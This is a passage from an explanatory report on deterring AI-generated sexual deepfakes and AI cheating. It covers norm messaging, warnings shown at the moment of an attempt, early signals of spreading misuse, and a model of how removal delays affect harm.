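A university can avoid the problem by telling students that most of them don't misuse AI, if that is true. The universities in the two student studies could say this, since about three-quarters of students in the Vietnamese list experiment had not cheated with ChatGPT and 82% of the Chinese medical students reported no AI misconduct. An employer whose workers resemble those in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey could not truthfully say that most staff are open about using AI, because 57% of respondents had hidden their use or passed off AI output as their own.

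The message also has to lower students' estimates of how many classmates cheat. Hearing that "three-quarters don't" can reassure students who think 60% cheat, but those who thought the figure was 5% will notice that a quarter do. A university could ask students for their estimates first and send the message only if most of them guess too high. Even then the effect may be small, since people who had overestimated in the piracy experiment showed no benefit.

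In Times Higher Education's *Universities must ‘break norms’ to combat cheating* (2023), Guy Curtis, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, recommends reminding students that most of them don't cheat. He claims that believing this can deter misconduct whether or not it is true. The advice comes from a literature review, not a trial of the message. Telling students this where it is false would be dishonest and probably unwise, because a student who sees half the row paste the assignment into a chatbot may stop believing the university's other statements about AI.

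For a platform, telling users that most people strongly object to sexual deepfakes seems safer than telling them how few people make them. Most adults have probably never wondered how many people do, and hearing that 92% don't could make the practice seem more common than they had imagined. The American survey of attitudes supports the claim that most people strongly object.

General reminders may do little, whichever norm they invoke. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people using a simulated social media feed, including one message about what others do and one about what others approve of. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. However, participants saw the message when they entered the platform and may have forgotten it by the time a harmful post appeared.

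### Warnings at the moment of the attempt

Warnings have worked better when people see them just as they are about to do something wrong. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, built a fake website that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. When 528 men aged 18 to 32 tried to visit it, the researchers randomly varied whether they saw a warning first. Without a warning, 60% went on to try to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, and 38% of those who saw the same text with an animation.

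If the groups were about equal in size, the text warning reduced attempts by somewhere between 7 and 27 percentage points, and the extra benefit of the animation could be due to chance. The study observed real behaviour by men who thought the site was genuine, and that behaviour is unusually close to sexual deepfake abuse. But the researchers measured clicks rather than uploads, and some of the men who turned back may have gone to another site.

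*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial that tested gentler, therapeutic warnings as well as deterrent ones, using a fake site for "barely legal" pornography. Three-quarters of the control group tried to enter, compared with 35% to 47% of people who saw a warning. Both types worked, and adding images made no difference. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, rates warnings of this kind as effective.

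Outside such trials, it is harder to tell whether people stop. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) helped develop a chatbot that appeared with a warning when people in the UK searched Pornhub for child sexual abuse material. According to IWF's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*, the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023, and such searches decreased. There was no comparison group, so some of the decrease could have had other causes. Slides on the evaluation, *reThink Chatbot*, report that the effect weakened over time and recommend changing the warning page.

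*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment in which the dark web search engine Ahmia rotated eight warnings and a neutral message over 70 days in late 2025. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports that every warning led to more clicks on a link to anonymous help than the neutral message did. The average click rate rose from around 9% before the redesign to around 16% after it. However, people who clicked for help did not necessarily stop searching, and the list of blocked terms included words as broad as "porn", so some people who saw a warning may not have been looking for sexual images of children. Google has made a similar change, replacing messages about illegality with ones about the harm of such searches and where to get help, according to *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026).

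An AI tool is well suited to giving such warnings because it receives the request before any image exists. It could refuse to make a nude image of a classmate, explain that doing so is abuse and may be a crime, and link to a helpline. Only the requester would see the warning, so it wouldn't advertise the practice to anyone else. It might also restore some of the disapproval that people avoid by asking a machine instead of a friend. The trials suggest that this is worth trying, but none of them involved an AI tool, and people who use a tool every day might learn to ignore its warnings.

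### Signals that misuse is spreading

Warnings deal with one person at a time. If misuse is spreading from user to user, a company may also want to restrict a feature before most people have heard of the trend. To do this, the company would need a signal that appears early in the trend and doesn't appear too often for other reasons.

| Signal | What the company would look for | What else could produce it |
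|---|---|---|
| New misusers per existing misuser | First-time misusers who had seen an earlier user's results | Friends with similar interests, or a news story that reached them all |
| Short doubling time | Daily misuse that doubles within a few days | A new feature, or a rise in every kind of use |
| Copied requests | Requests that repeat the wording of earlier ones | One person with many accounts, or a harmless joke |
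| High-status example | A very widely followed account showing off the tool | A post that nobody imitates |

The number of new misusers per existing misuser comes closest to measuring a cascade. If each misuser brings in 0.8 others on average, one person leads to $1/(1 - 0.8) = 5$ misusers in total, including the first, and the trend dies out. If the number is above 1, misuse keeps growing until few willing people remain. But to calculate this number, the company has to know who influenced whom, and friends who misuse the tool because they are similar would look in its records as if they had influenced each other.

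Doubling time is much easier to measure. The number of Grok's images rose fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next. If that growth had been steady, the number would have doubled about every two and a half days, but the real increase may have been closer to a single jump.

Of these signals, only a high-status example can appear before misuse has grown. A company could temporarily tighten its safeguards whenever an account with millions of followers posts a borderline picture. It may be reluctant to do so if the account belongs to its owner, as one such account did on X.

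Ghosh and colleagues instead suggest that platforms investigate whether frequent requests can help them decide which accounts to review, an idea the researchers did not test. On Civitai, the most active 20% of people who requested depictions of real people posted 56% of those requests. Platforms could review heavy users without working out whether they were copying anyone, but this would miss people who each try something once.

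An early alarm will often be wrong. Suppose a company sees 1,000 sudden rises in some kind of image request each year, and 10 of them will become waves of misuse. A sensitive alarm catches 9 of the 10 but also goes off for 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. Waiting four more days might cut the false alarms to 10, but if misuse doubles every two days, daily misuse in each real wave will be four times as high by then.

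How much evidence a company needs before acting on a warning of misuse should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Removing altered photos from a gallery for a day barely affects ordinary users, so a company could do it on weak evidence. Suspending thousands of accounts by mistake does more harm, so a person should look at the requests first. This proposal is based on comparing those harms and has not been tested.

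### What a two-day delay costs

Suppose users make 100 sexual deepfakes on the first day of a trend, and the daily number doubles every two days. By the end of day 10 they have made about 7,500. By the end of day 12 they have made about 15,200. A company that stops the trend 48 hours later therefore allows roughly twice as much misuse in total. Once growth is well under way, a delay multiplies the total by about

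$2^{\text{delay}/\text{doubling time}}$

so the same 48 hours adds only about 22% if misuse doubles once a week. The calculation assumes that growth would not have slowed by itself and that the company's action stops all further misuse.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them. The 48 hours apply to each image separately and start when the platform receives the request, which may be days after the image appeared. Removal can spare a victim much further exposure. But the duty to remove images doesn't require a company to stop its tool from making new ones, so a platform could meet every deadline while the number of victims kept doubling.

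Removing pictures would slow the trend only to the extent that people are copying what they see. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) modelled this effect for ordinary posts in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*. They used Twitter data on two hashtags, #climatescam and #americafirst, from the second half of 2022 to estimate how quickly posts lead to further posts. They then calculated what would happen if the platform removed each harmful post after a set delay.

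Let $n$ be the number of harmful posts that one harmful post directly prompts if it stays up, and $n_d$ the number it prompts before the platform removes it after delay $d$. Counting the posts that follow from those posts as well, the share of harmful follow-on content that removal prevents is

$\dfrac{n - n_d}{1 - n_d}$

For #climatescam, $n$ was typically 0.75, so one harmful post led to a chain of four posts on average, including itself. Removing harmful posts after 24 hours lowers $n$ to about 0.65 and the average chain to about 2.8 posts, a 29% reduction. The 24-hour results in the table are Schneider and Rizoiu's own, and the others come from putting their typical values into their formulas.

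| Time until removal | Harm prevented, #climatescam | Harm prevented, #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 48 hours | 26% | 12% |

In this model, removing a post after 48 hours instead of 24 makes little difference, because a typical post has prompted half of its direct responses within 15 minutes. Most of the benefit of faster removal comes in the first hour. Removal also prevents a larger share of harm when posts are more contagious, since each response it prevents would have led to more responses of its own.

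The model and the doubling example seem to conflict on how much harm delay causes because they describe different situations. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that $n$ is below 1, so every chain eventually dies out. In the example, misuse is still growing. If imitation were the only cause, each case would have to lead to more than one other. Their model suits an ordinary week on a platform, when a few altered photos prompt a few more, but it would underestimate the harm from delay at the start of a surge.

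Schneider and Rizoiu's model is about people replying to and sharing posts about climate change and politics, and they did not remove any posts to check its predictions. Removal might prevent less imitation than the model implies, because someone who has seen Grok undress a stranger can remember how to do it after X deletes the picture.

They do suggest, as a rule of thumb, that moderators concentrate on content where $n$ is above 0.8, because removing it can prevent more than half of the harm. That threshold is for choosing which posts to review, and this research has not validated it or any of the other signals described here for AI misuse. A company could try to validate a signal by setting its threshold on past surges and checking how well it would have predicted later ones, counting both the false alarms and the days it would have saved. Large surges are rare, though, and when a company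 has stepped in to stop one, nobody can know how big it would have become.
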